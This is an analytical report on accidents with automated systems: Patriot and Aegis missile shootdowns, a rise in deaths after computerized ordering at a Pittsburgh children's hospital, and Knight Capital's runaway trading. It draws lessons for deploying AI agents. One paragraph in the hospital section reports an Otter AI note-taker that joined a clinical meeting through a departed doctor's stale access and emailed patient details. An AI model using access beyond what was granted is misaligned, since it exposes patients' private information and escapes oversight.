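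2. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. He meant only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it.
4. The first launcher to become ready fired at once.
5. The missile turned on its own seeker as it neared the expected target. There was no ballistic missile to find, but a Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the missile hit it and killed the pilot.

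An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. If he is right, the accident was due to lapsed supervision rather than a failure to stop the missile, since the people in charge did not understand what the system was about to do. It was also due to an uncontrolled change, because the standby arrangement was improvised during a war and gave an ordinary order a new and lethal effect. A rehearsal with the batteries in automatic mode could have revealed the problem.

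American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the campaign, so 2 of 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. That figure is often quoted, but 11 engagements are too few to establish a reliable error rate. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 52%. The figure also excludes friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely.

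### Which mode the crews were using

The sources differ on how much the computer did alone. Hawley writes that the batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in "some of the incidents" Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved a shot at a wrongly identified track. They count three incidents in 2003, including one in which a Patriot battery was itself mistaken for an enemy system, but don't say which of them involved semi-automatic mode. Both accounts could be true if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the shot, but Hawley doesn't say which mode that crew was using.

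Requiring a person's approval might have prevented the accident if the computer fired alone, but if a person approved the shot, that safeguard was already in place and failed. In that case, the likely reason would be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. Investigators found a culture in which crews were told to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Hawley concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, because the crew adds no independent judgement.

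A separate review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also recommended more operator control and better training. Its support is useful because much of the other evidence comes from Hawley and his colleagues. But the board attributed the accidents to a series of human and machine failures. It faulted Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating procedures, and better training would not have stopped the computer from misidentifying aircraft.

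### The comparison with Aegis

The US Navy has long run a similar system, called Aegis, on its cruisers and destroyers. It also tracks objects by radar, labels them and can fire without a person's approval. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organization can encourage or discourage automation bias. They describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

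| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Three separate settings, which the crew can turn on one at a time or together |
| Automatic firing | Yes, unless an operator halts it | Yes, unless an operator halts it |
| People involved | Two operators in a battery's control van, under a battalion headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Written guidance | 2002 manual makes automatic engagement the default | 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction |
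| Training | Fixed drills | Continual training, with responsibility placed on the crew |

The contrast is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is thin. The Navy manual does warn that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells crews that if time is short and they cannot get a correct reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". That instruction would not have protected a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, such as the Tornado.

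Aegis and Patriot also differ in design. Aegis lets a crew automate some parts of identification and keep others manual, whereas Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that it offered little between manual control and full automation. Some of the apparent difference between the two services may therefore come from the equipment.

Their missions differ too. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave only seconds to decide. That pushes an organization towards automatic firing and makes mistakes more likely whatever the organization does. The Army could have had more accidents than the Navy for that reason alone. No one offers a comparable error rate for Aegis either, so it isn't clear that the Navy did better. With only two services and a handful of accidents, the comparison can show that organizations run similar machines differently, but not how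 much the difference in training or staffing affected safety.

### When the crew was wrong

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The cruiser's crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before.

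According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack, and fired on it. Automation bias cannot explain this, because the crew would have been right to trust the computer. Later Navy research pointed to other causes, including the display's design and people's tendency to interpret information to fit what they already expect.

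The *Vincennes* is therefore a serious problem for any simple rule that people should make the final decision. More people took part than in a Patriot van, and they had correct information in front of them. But the case fits the idea that supervising such a system takes practice under realistic conditions. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco describe how the Navy concluded, after more than ten years of research, that Aegis crews needed to train as teams and learn to handle ambiguous situations. Hawley and the Defense Science Board made very similar recommendations for Patriot.

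The Navy manual that warns about faulty equipment dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so the attitude that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the Navy may be partly a result of that accident. The Army could have learned from it as well. But Hawley and his colleagues found no mention of the *Vincennes* in the Army's human-factors reports on Patriot, although other researchers had written about it widely.

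A more recent accident suggests that the Navy did not retain its lessons everywhere. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier over the Red Sea. The first hit one jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) explains how this happened, drawing on the Navy's investigation.

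The strike group's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks, and nobody had dealt with it properly. A data link that shares aircraft positions was also down for about three hours that evening. The *Gettysburg*'s crew nevertheless believed both were working and all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the returning jets "unknown" and then mistook them for incoming missiles. The written warning about unreliable identification equipment was more than thirty years old by then, and the crew had gradually stopped following it.

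The ship had also practiced little with the carrier it was protecting. The two were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea, and one official complained that a joint exercise had lasted only two days. The U.S. Navy's summary of the findings lists the lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and the fact that people aboard did not challenge the mistake forcefully. These are failures of supervision, and the published accounts do not identify automatic firing as a cause.

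The crew of the *Gettysburg* also nearly failed to stop the engagement. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet. It could have mattered for a third jet, which the crew had targeted but did not fire on.

### What the Army changed

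The Air Force, which controls Patriot's use in combat, reacted to the F/A-18's loss by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No more shootdowns followed, though there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Getting approval can take longer than a missile takes to arrive, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. A comparable restriction was still in force in 2017.

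The Army's own changes were more targeted. It replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, the system cannot fire at a track until an operator explicitly consents. This removes the ambiguity that led to the F/A-18's loss, because bringing a launcher to ready no longer amounts to an order to fire.

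The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the pair of operators in a van to a larger command post for each battalion, modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 accidents and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong.

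For a test in 2006, the Army gave a unit the new command post and new software written partly to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team watched the unit prepare and reported that it was completing its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The Army nevertheless mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance when it requested the software's release.

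This is better evidence about training than the comparison with the Navy, because the service and the mission stayed the same. The software and command arrangements had improved, but the training was still poor and similar mistakes recurred. However, no better-trained unit took the same test for comparison. The new software may also have had faults, as testers reported lost network connections and tracks that dropped off the display.

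Hawley's team later worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate the training they thought was missing, which was repeated practice on hard cases with expert feedback. The results were positive, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change its teaching. After a later Patriot test, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, found that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

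Staff turnover made this harder to fix. The team used an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes 5,000 hours of practice, or more than two years of full-time work. The Army's personnel system often moved operators to other jobs before they could reach that level, so a longer course alone would not solve the problem.

In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still not much longer, most of the changes were additions to old courses, and crews did not stay in their jobs long enough. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He did not think Patriot units were high-reliability organizations. The Pentagon required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice, he wrote, it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls, so the requirement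 had done little to help.

He recommended learning from experience where the system is reliable and training people on the cases where it isn't. Like Bainbridge, though, he doubted that even a well-trained crew could stay alert through long uneventful periods. He did not conclude that armies should give up automatic firing. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm any crew that tried to approve each shot, and a crew that trusts the system too little can also cause a disaster.

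### The Kuwait incident of 2026

Patriot came under suspicion again after three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

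Kuwait operates Patriot, and an article in New Lines Magazine linked the incident to the danger of giving AI control over weapons. The article mentions the 2003 accidents and raises the question of whether software or people failed to recognize the aircraft. It presents no evidence that automation played a part, and says the cause may never become public.

Later reporting suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a Patriot, had shot the jets down. According to The War Zone, a military news site, The Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with early reports who said it was an F/A-18. Sources for Air & Space Forces Magazine also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, and AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the fighter may have been responding to Iranian drones.

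Video of the incident appears to show a fighter attacking at close range, probably with heat-seeking missiles. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, cautions that nobody had confirmed the footage was genuine. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that the aircraft's radar can find a target and aim such a missile automatically, but that the pilot must press the trigger to launch it. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

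Central Command's phrase "air defenses" could cover either a fighter or a missile battery, so it does not show which one fired. Neither Central Command nor Kuwait appears to have published investigation findings. In September 2026, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the US Congressional Research Service had listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire, which confirms the kind of accident but not its cause. No public evidence shows that automation contributed, and the most detailed reports describe a pilot who fired on three friendly aircraft within sight.

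## Hospitals: electronic ordering in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh replaced handwritten orders with a computer system over six days. In the next five months, the death rate among children transferred there from other hospitals more than doubled. Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same product about a year later and had no such rise. The children's hospital at Stanford, a customer of the same vendor, switched in 2007, and its death rate fell.

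The ordering software changed how doctors, nurses and pharmacists worked together, though it was not an AI agent and, unlike Patriot in automatic mode, did nothing until a person entered an order. The three hospitals introduced similar software but prepared for it differently, and all of them counted deaths before and after.

### How the system changed an urgent order

With computerized physician order entry (CPOE), doctors enter their orders for drugs, tests and treatment into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The software eliminates illegible handwriting and can warn about a dangerous dose. American hospitals felt pressure to buy it after the Institute of Medicine published a report on patient safety in 1999 and the Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large employers, took up the cause. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* later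 pooled 16 studies and found about half as many medication errors with CPOE as with paper, though it left out studies of children.

In Pittsburgh, doctors expecting a critically ill child used to write orders before the child arrived, so that the drugs would be ready. At the bedside, a written order took seconds, and a nurse could go to a dispensing machine and make up the drug right away. Joseph Carcillo, a specialist in children's intensive care at the University of Pittsburgh, described the old practice in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). His account and The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) show how the new system lengthened the process:

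1. Staff waited for the child to arrive and registered the child in the computer, which accepted no orders before then.
2. The doctor went to a computer and entered the order, which could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child in intensive care.
3. A nurse activated the order.
4. The pharmacy reviewed and processed it.
5. The nurse could then obtain the drug and give it to the child.

The system locked an order while a pharmacist was working on it, so if the child got worse in the meantime, the doctor could not add anything for a while. The screen also froze at times. Because each step had to wait for the one before, any hold-up delayed the drug.

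The extra steps had a purpose, since a pharmacist who reviews an order may catch a wrong dose. On an ordinary ward, where a drug may not be due for hours, a few minutes' delay seldom matters. Carcillo thought the designers had such wards in mind and guessed that the system worked well there.

### Deaths before and after

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, tested whether the new system had reduced deaths among transferred children. Before the switch, 39 of 1,394 such children died, compared with 36 of 548 in the five months after it. The hospital admitted about the same number each month in both periods, so at the old rate about 15 would have died in those five months. After adjusting for other factors that affect mortality, the researchers found the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the switch (95% confidence interval 1.94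 to 5.55).

In Seattle, *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covered all admissions to a 20-bed children's intensive care unit. At Stanford, a 2010 study by Christopher Longhurst, the hospital's chief medical information officer, and eight co-authors covered the whole hospital except obstetric patients.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
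|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to CPOE | October 2002 | Late 2003 | November 2007 |
| Patients studied | 1,942 transferred children | 2,533 children in intensive care | 97,495 discharges |
| Time before and after | 13 months and 5 months | 13 months and 13 months | Almost 7 years and 18 months |
| Mortality before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.008 deaths per 100 discharges |
| Mortality after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.716 deaths per 100 discharges |
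| Result after adjustment | Odds of death 3.28 times as high | No significant change | Mortality 20% lower |

The Stanford team estimated that its hospital had 36 fewer deaths than expected over 18 months. The confidence interval for the 20% fall in mortality runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true improvement could be very small.

Seattle's results for transferred children are the most comparable to Pittsburgh's, but the unit had only 284 of these patients. Their death rate fell from 9.6% (12 of 125) before the switch to 6.29% (10 of 159) after it. With so few deaths, the odds of dying could have fallen by about three quarters or risen by about half. The figures therefore don't show that CPOE saved lives in Seattle, but they make a threefold increase like Pittsburgh's unlikely there.

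### What the hospitals prepared differently

Pittsburgh made the final switch to electronic ordering in six days, but it had begun designing the system in 2001, according to *The Introduction of Computerized Physician Order Entry and Change Management* (Upperman, Staley and colleagues, 2005). Critics of the project focused on its speed. *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls* (Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner, 2006) called a six-day installation "an audacious task" and said the hospital had used off-the-shelf software without adapting it to children's intensive care. Stanford also made a "big-bang" switch, according to *Finally some good news about CPOE* in Today's Hospitalist, so a fast changeover cannot fully explain what happened at Pittsburgh.

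Stanford adapted its software heavily and spent almost two years on the project before going live, according to Longhurst's interview in Healthcare Innovation, *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). He concluded that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it", citing research on more than 60 hospitals in which CPOE systems varied greatly in how well they prevented medication errors, and the best performers used software from different vendors.

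The hospitals differed in their use of order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders for a common situation. A doctor treating a child with a severe infection can call up the usual drugs, fluids and tests together instead of searching for each one. Pittsburgh had no working order sets at the start, which The Hospitalist lists among the causes of delay. Seattle prepared some before its switch, and Stanford had already used them on paper. Seattle's were far from perfect, though they would still have saved doctors some clicks. Leu, Morelli and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Systematic update of computerized physician order entry order sets* that the hospital had created them opportunistically, by an ad hoc process.

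Seattle also kept a way for staff to get drugs outside the computer system in an emergency. Pittsburgh had closed that route so that every order would go through the software's safety checks. Carcillo had wanted an alternative for children who needed drugs quickly, but said a hospital would reply that having one left it no reason to own the system. In the terms used for accidents with AI agents, Pittsburgh lacked a fallback procedure, which would have helped with frozen screens and locked orders, and perhaps with children who had just arrived.

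Doctors could no longer place orders before a patient arrived, which may have been especially harmful. Longhurst thought this change had probably affected mortality among certain patients, because the Pittsburgh study followed only transferred children, the group for whom doctors used to order ahead.

The new way of working also kept Pittsburgh's doctors and nurses at computers and away from the bedside. Seattle's leaders anticipated this because they had worked with their counterparts in Pittsburgh before their own switch, as Del Beccaro and colleagues acknowledged. They stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face. Pittsburgh's mortality study did not appear until December 2005, about two years after Seattle went live, so a hospital that relied on published research would have missed the warning.

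Stanford began its project the month after that study appeared. Its managers gave the board a dashboard of 32 indicators, which included mortality because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. The managers also tracked how often doctors still gave orders verbally, and how long urgent drugs, scans and laboratory tests took after they were ordered. The times for drugs, scans and tests all got shorter.

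The choice of measures mattered because drug safety could improve while survival worsened. An earlier study in Pittsburgh found that harm from drugs fell significantly after the switch. Managers who watched only that measure would have considered the project a success.

People listed Pittsburgh's missing preparations after the deaths, but most of the items described the hospital as it was on the day it switched to electronic ordering. Gesteland and colleagues argued that the hospital might not have foreseen the deaths but should have foreseen the delays. Seattle is a slightly better test of the explanation, because its leaders identified and corrected the problems before they knew their own results.

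### How a delay can go unnoticed

The Pittsburgh hospital lost, among other things, an informal check, an unwritten step by which people catch errors. When a doctor and a nurse stand at the same bedside, the nurse hears the order and knows how urgent it is. If the drug doesn't come, the nurse asks about it. On a screen, a nurse sees the drug and the scheduled time, and a late time may look deliberate.

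A case published by PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US government agency, shows how this can delay treatment. An elderly man came into hospital with acute cholangitis, a dangerous infection of the bile ducts. After a series of problems with order entry and poor communication, his antibiotics were not due until 24 hours after admission. None of the nurses who looked after him over two shifts asked why a seriously ill patient was getting no antibiotics. They might have missed the error on a paper chart too, but a short conversation between doctor and nurse could have caught it.

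*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel, Metlay and Cohen, 2005) is a systematic study of such problems at a teaching hospital. Between 2002 and 2004, the researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors, held 32 long interviews and five focus groups, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They identified 22 ways the CPOE system made medication errors more likely.

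Staff still put reminders to renew antibiotics on the paper charts, but doctors now ordered through the computer and overlooked them. Doctors also mistook the pharmacy's list of stock for guidance on doses. A doctor who saw that the pharmacy kept a drug in 10 mg tablets, for instance, might assume that 10 mg was a normal dose. The software also split a patient's drugs across several screens, which made it hard to see them all together.

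Three quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing these risks, and Koppel and colleagues inferred that the risks arose weekly or more often. They did not count how many patients were harmed. Supporters of CPOE also objected that the team had studied only one hospital, which had since stopped using the system, first developed in the late 1960s. Newer software may have fixed some of the screens, but people can still miss a check when they start to work in a new place without their old reminders.

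If the delays caused the harm in Pittsburgh, that harm also differs from the kind in a simple model that multiplies the number of wrong actions by the loss from each. The doctors may have ordered the right drug every time. A hospital that counts only wrong orders would miss the harm from correct orders that arrive too late.

### Weaknesses of the three studies

All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at around the same time could explain the results. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, pointed out that CPOE was only one of five changes the Pittsburgh hospital made together, which included moving drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. The hospital's managers were responsible for the other changes too, so the objection does not clear the organization,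 but it does mean that nobody can say which change caused the harm or which preparation would have prevented it.

More seriously, the Pittsburgh researchers never measured the delays. They had good data on deaths, but the explanation for the deaths relies on what staff described. Gesteland and colleagues raised this objection, though they accepted that the rise in deaths was real.

The five months after the switch ran from autumn to early spring, when more children may have been seriously ill. Han and colleagues compared those months with the same months a year earlier and still found a rise. They also used a standard score to account for how ill each child was, but they wrote that their design could not establish cause and effect.

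Five months is a short time, and *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a study of an emergency department, raises the objection that doctors had not yet adapted to their new routines. This is a good reason not to blame CPOE for a lasting increase in deaths. Longhurst said the whole rise came in the first three months, and Pittsburgh's staff later reversed it. But the objection also fits the idea that the danger is greatest while an organization is still learning to run a system it already depends on.

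The hospitals also studied different patients. Before the switch, transferred children in Seattle died at more than three times the rate of those in Pittsburgh, probably because Seattle counted only children in intensive care while Pittsburgh included those who went to other wards. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven specialists examined the two papers and judged them "almost non-comparable" because, in their view, the hospitals had introduced the system differently and the researchers had studied it differently.

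Stanford's fall in mortality may not be due to CPOE alone. In 2005, the hospital had introduced rapid response teams, which go to patients whose condition is getting worse. Deaths fell after that and fell again after the switch to CPOE, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*. The pre-CPOE comparison period began in 2001, so it included years without the teams. The researchers adjusted for several factors, but the hospital's announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), says that other improvements in care may have contributed. Longhurst found no significant fall in harm from drugs, which was already rare. He suggested that faster treatment and easier access to nurses' notes might explain the lower mortality.

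Hospitals with good results also tend to credit their own preparation. Keene and colleagues followed 1,291 children in intensive care at another hospital, found no change in mortality, and credited careful preparation, adjustments for each unit and strong technical support. A hospital that prepared just as carefully but had bad results might have published nothing. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) praised the Pittsburgh team's courage in publishing and called such failures "all too common".

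### Results across many hospitals

Larger studies suggest that most hospitals introduce electronic records without a detectable rise in deaths. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, at 17 hospitals that introduced new record systems in 2011 and 2012. They compared the 90 days before each switch with the 90 days after, using 399 other hospitals in the same regions as controls.

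Deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15% at the 17 hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.06). Deaths, readmissions and a standard measure of safety problems did not change significantly relative to the other hospitals. All 17 had switched in a single day, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research. These results are further evidence that a quick switch doesn't usually lead to many deaths.

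The study has a control group, which the studies of the three children's hospitals lacked, and it covers the early months, when trouble seems most likely. But its average could hide a large rise in deaths at one hospital. If deaths doubled at one of 17 equally large hospitals and stayed the same at the rest, the average would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, roughly the rise Barnett and colleagues recorded. Nothing suggests this happened. The patients were also mostly elderly adults on all kinds of wards, and few of them would have needed a drug within minutes.

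Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013), in *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, compared 708 hospitals in the two years before and after adoption and found slightly lower mortality afterward. A broader review, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, counted 23 results with a significant fall in deaths, 29 with no significant effect and 2 with a rise.

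Temporary problems may be more common than deaths. After one large academic health system replaced its records software, safety reports about children's medication rose fivefold, then returned to normal after three months, according to *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*. Some of the rise may have come from staff watching the new system more closely.

Pittsburgh was therefore an exception, so a local cause is more plausible than a general fault in CPOE. The large studies cannot confirm that the cause was poor preparation, because they recorded when hospitals switched and what happened to patients, but not how well each hospital had prepared.

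### AI agents in hospitals

Unlike CPOE software, an AI agent with access to patients' records could change an order itself. Hospitals have begun to use such agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 American officials responsible for health security and AI strategy. Of these, 28% said their organizations already had agents in live use, and another 44% said theirs were testing them. At 72% of the organizations, AI tools or agents had at least occasionally gone into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals and benefits from concern about the problem.

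In September 2024, an AI note-taker made by Otter joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital without anyone's approval. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation list. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that the tool joined through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. Twelve of the recipients had also left.

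This was a case of excess authority, because the note-taker used access that the hospital had given to a person and never withdrawn. A routine for removing former staff from meetings would have prevented the leak, whatever the quality of the software. The same routine would be less effective against an agent that a current employee connects without permission.

Much less is known about harm to patients. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reports that 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 9%, or 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% were unsure. The most common tools were ambient scribes, which listen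 to a consultation and draft the notes, so the figures mostly concern software that advises or writes rather than agents that act.

The survey cannot provide an error rate, because nobody recorded how often the hospitals used AI or checked the leaders' impressions. The large share of leaders who were unsure may be the most useful finding, since a hospital that cannot tell whether an error reached a patient will struggle to learn from it. In August 2026 ECRI (2026) extended its reporting network to cover AI errors, malfunctions and near misses, and asked for more data. American hospitals had no central system for tracking such errors.

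ECRI ranked AI first on its list of health technology hazards for 2025 and the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026. *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* warns that AI can endanger patients if hospitals do not assess and manage it properly. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* also warns that hospitals plan too little for system outages, when staff have to work without their computers. Both lists reflect expert judgement about risk and do not count injuries.

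By November 2026 ECRI was planning to work with the US Food and Drug Administration to track how AI medical devices perform after hospitals start using them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate the devices. He urged buyers to decide how they would detect failures and who could take a device offline.

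There is little evidence on whether AI agents make hospital patients safer or less safe. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, reviewed the research and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, with few studies that followed agents in routine care. No one appears to have compared patients' outcomes in hospitals that prepared well for agents with outcomes in hospitals that did not. Han and colleagues could detect the rise in Pittsburgh because the hospital had 13 months of comparable records from before the switch. A hospital that adopts agents informally may not know when their use began, which would make a similar before-and-after comparison difficult.

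## Finance: Knight Capital in 2012 and the bank outages of November 2026

On 1 August 2012, a trading system at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Unlike the new software in Pittsburgh, which had slowed doctors and nurses down, Knight's system did its damage by working much faster than the people watching it.

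The system, called SMARS, followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it traded without a person approving each order. The fullest account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

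### How old code went live again

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. SMARS split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched Power Peg on again, it would have sent child orders endlessly.

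The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code to take part and meant it to replace Power Peg. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would send an order to the exchange's programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if it had the old code.

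Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Releasing software in stages is normally a good precaution, but it did not reveal the mistake here because the exchange's programme had not yet opened.

Knight had a last chance to catch the mistake on the morning of 1 August. Between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem later.

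### Forty-five minutes without a stop

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, and SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Other investors were affected too, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

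Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so the failure was in stopping the trading. The firm's main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the firm's limits, so staff had to remember them. The new positions were collecting in an account that also held leftover positions from other sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

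That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing a recent change is often sensible, but this restored the version that contained Power Peg. Because incoming orders still carried the flag, those seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

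A well-rehearsed procedure for undoing releases would not have saved Knight, and might have led the team to make the same mistake sooner. The team needed an instruction to disconnect SMARS from the market first and look for the cause afterwards. The SEC also concluded that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a halt after five minutes might have limited it to roughly $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed out its positions.

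### Which routines Knight lacked

| Missing routine | What happened without it | Failure type |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each release by a second technician | Nobody noticed the missed server | Uncontrolled change |
| Retesting old code after a related change | Power Peg lost its stopping rule in 2005 and nobody found out | Uncontrolled change |
| A person assigned to read error messages | Staff ignored 97 emails | Lapsed supervision |
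| Automatic limits on what SMARS could send | A system handling 212 orders made over 4 million trades | Excess authority |
| A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Engineers experimented while SMARS was still trading | Failed stop |

The deployment was premature because the group responsible for SMARS had no written procedures for releasing software, although other groups at Knight did.

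The SEC wrote that a simple double-check "could have" found the missed server and averted the accident. That is plausible, since anyone comparing the eight machines would have seen that one was different. But the SEC was making a case against Knight and had reason to stress the missing controls. Its order also doesn't cover brokers that lacked the same controls and had no accident, so it can't show how much the missing controls raised the risk of one.

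### The rule that already applied

Knight was already under a legal duty to have several of these controls. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets, and most of it took effect on 14 July 2011. Under the rule, a broker must:

- block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance
- block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set limits on price or size
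- keep a written description of its controls and review at least once a year how well they work
- have its chief executive certify each year that the controls comply.

The SEC found that Knight had violated all four requirements and fined it $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost. The SEC (2013) described the settlement as the first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight assessed itself before the deadline and concluded that it complied. Its compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to record that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" for complying, rather than that it complied. The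 SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error. The written description of the controls was still incomplete in July.

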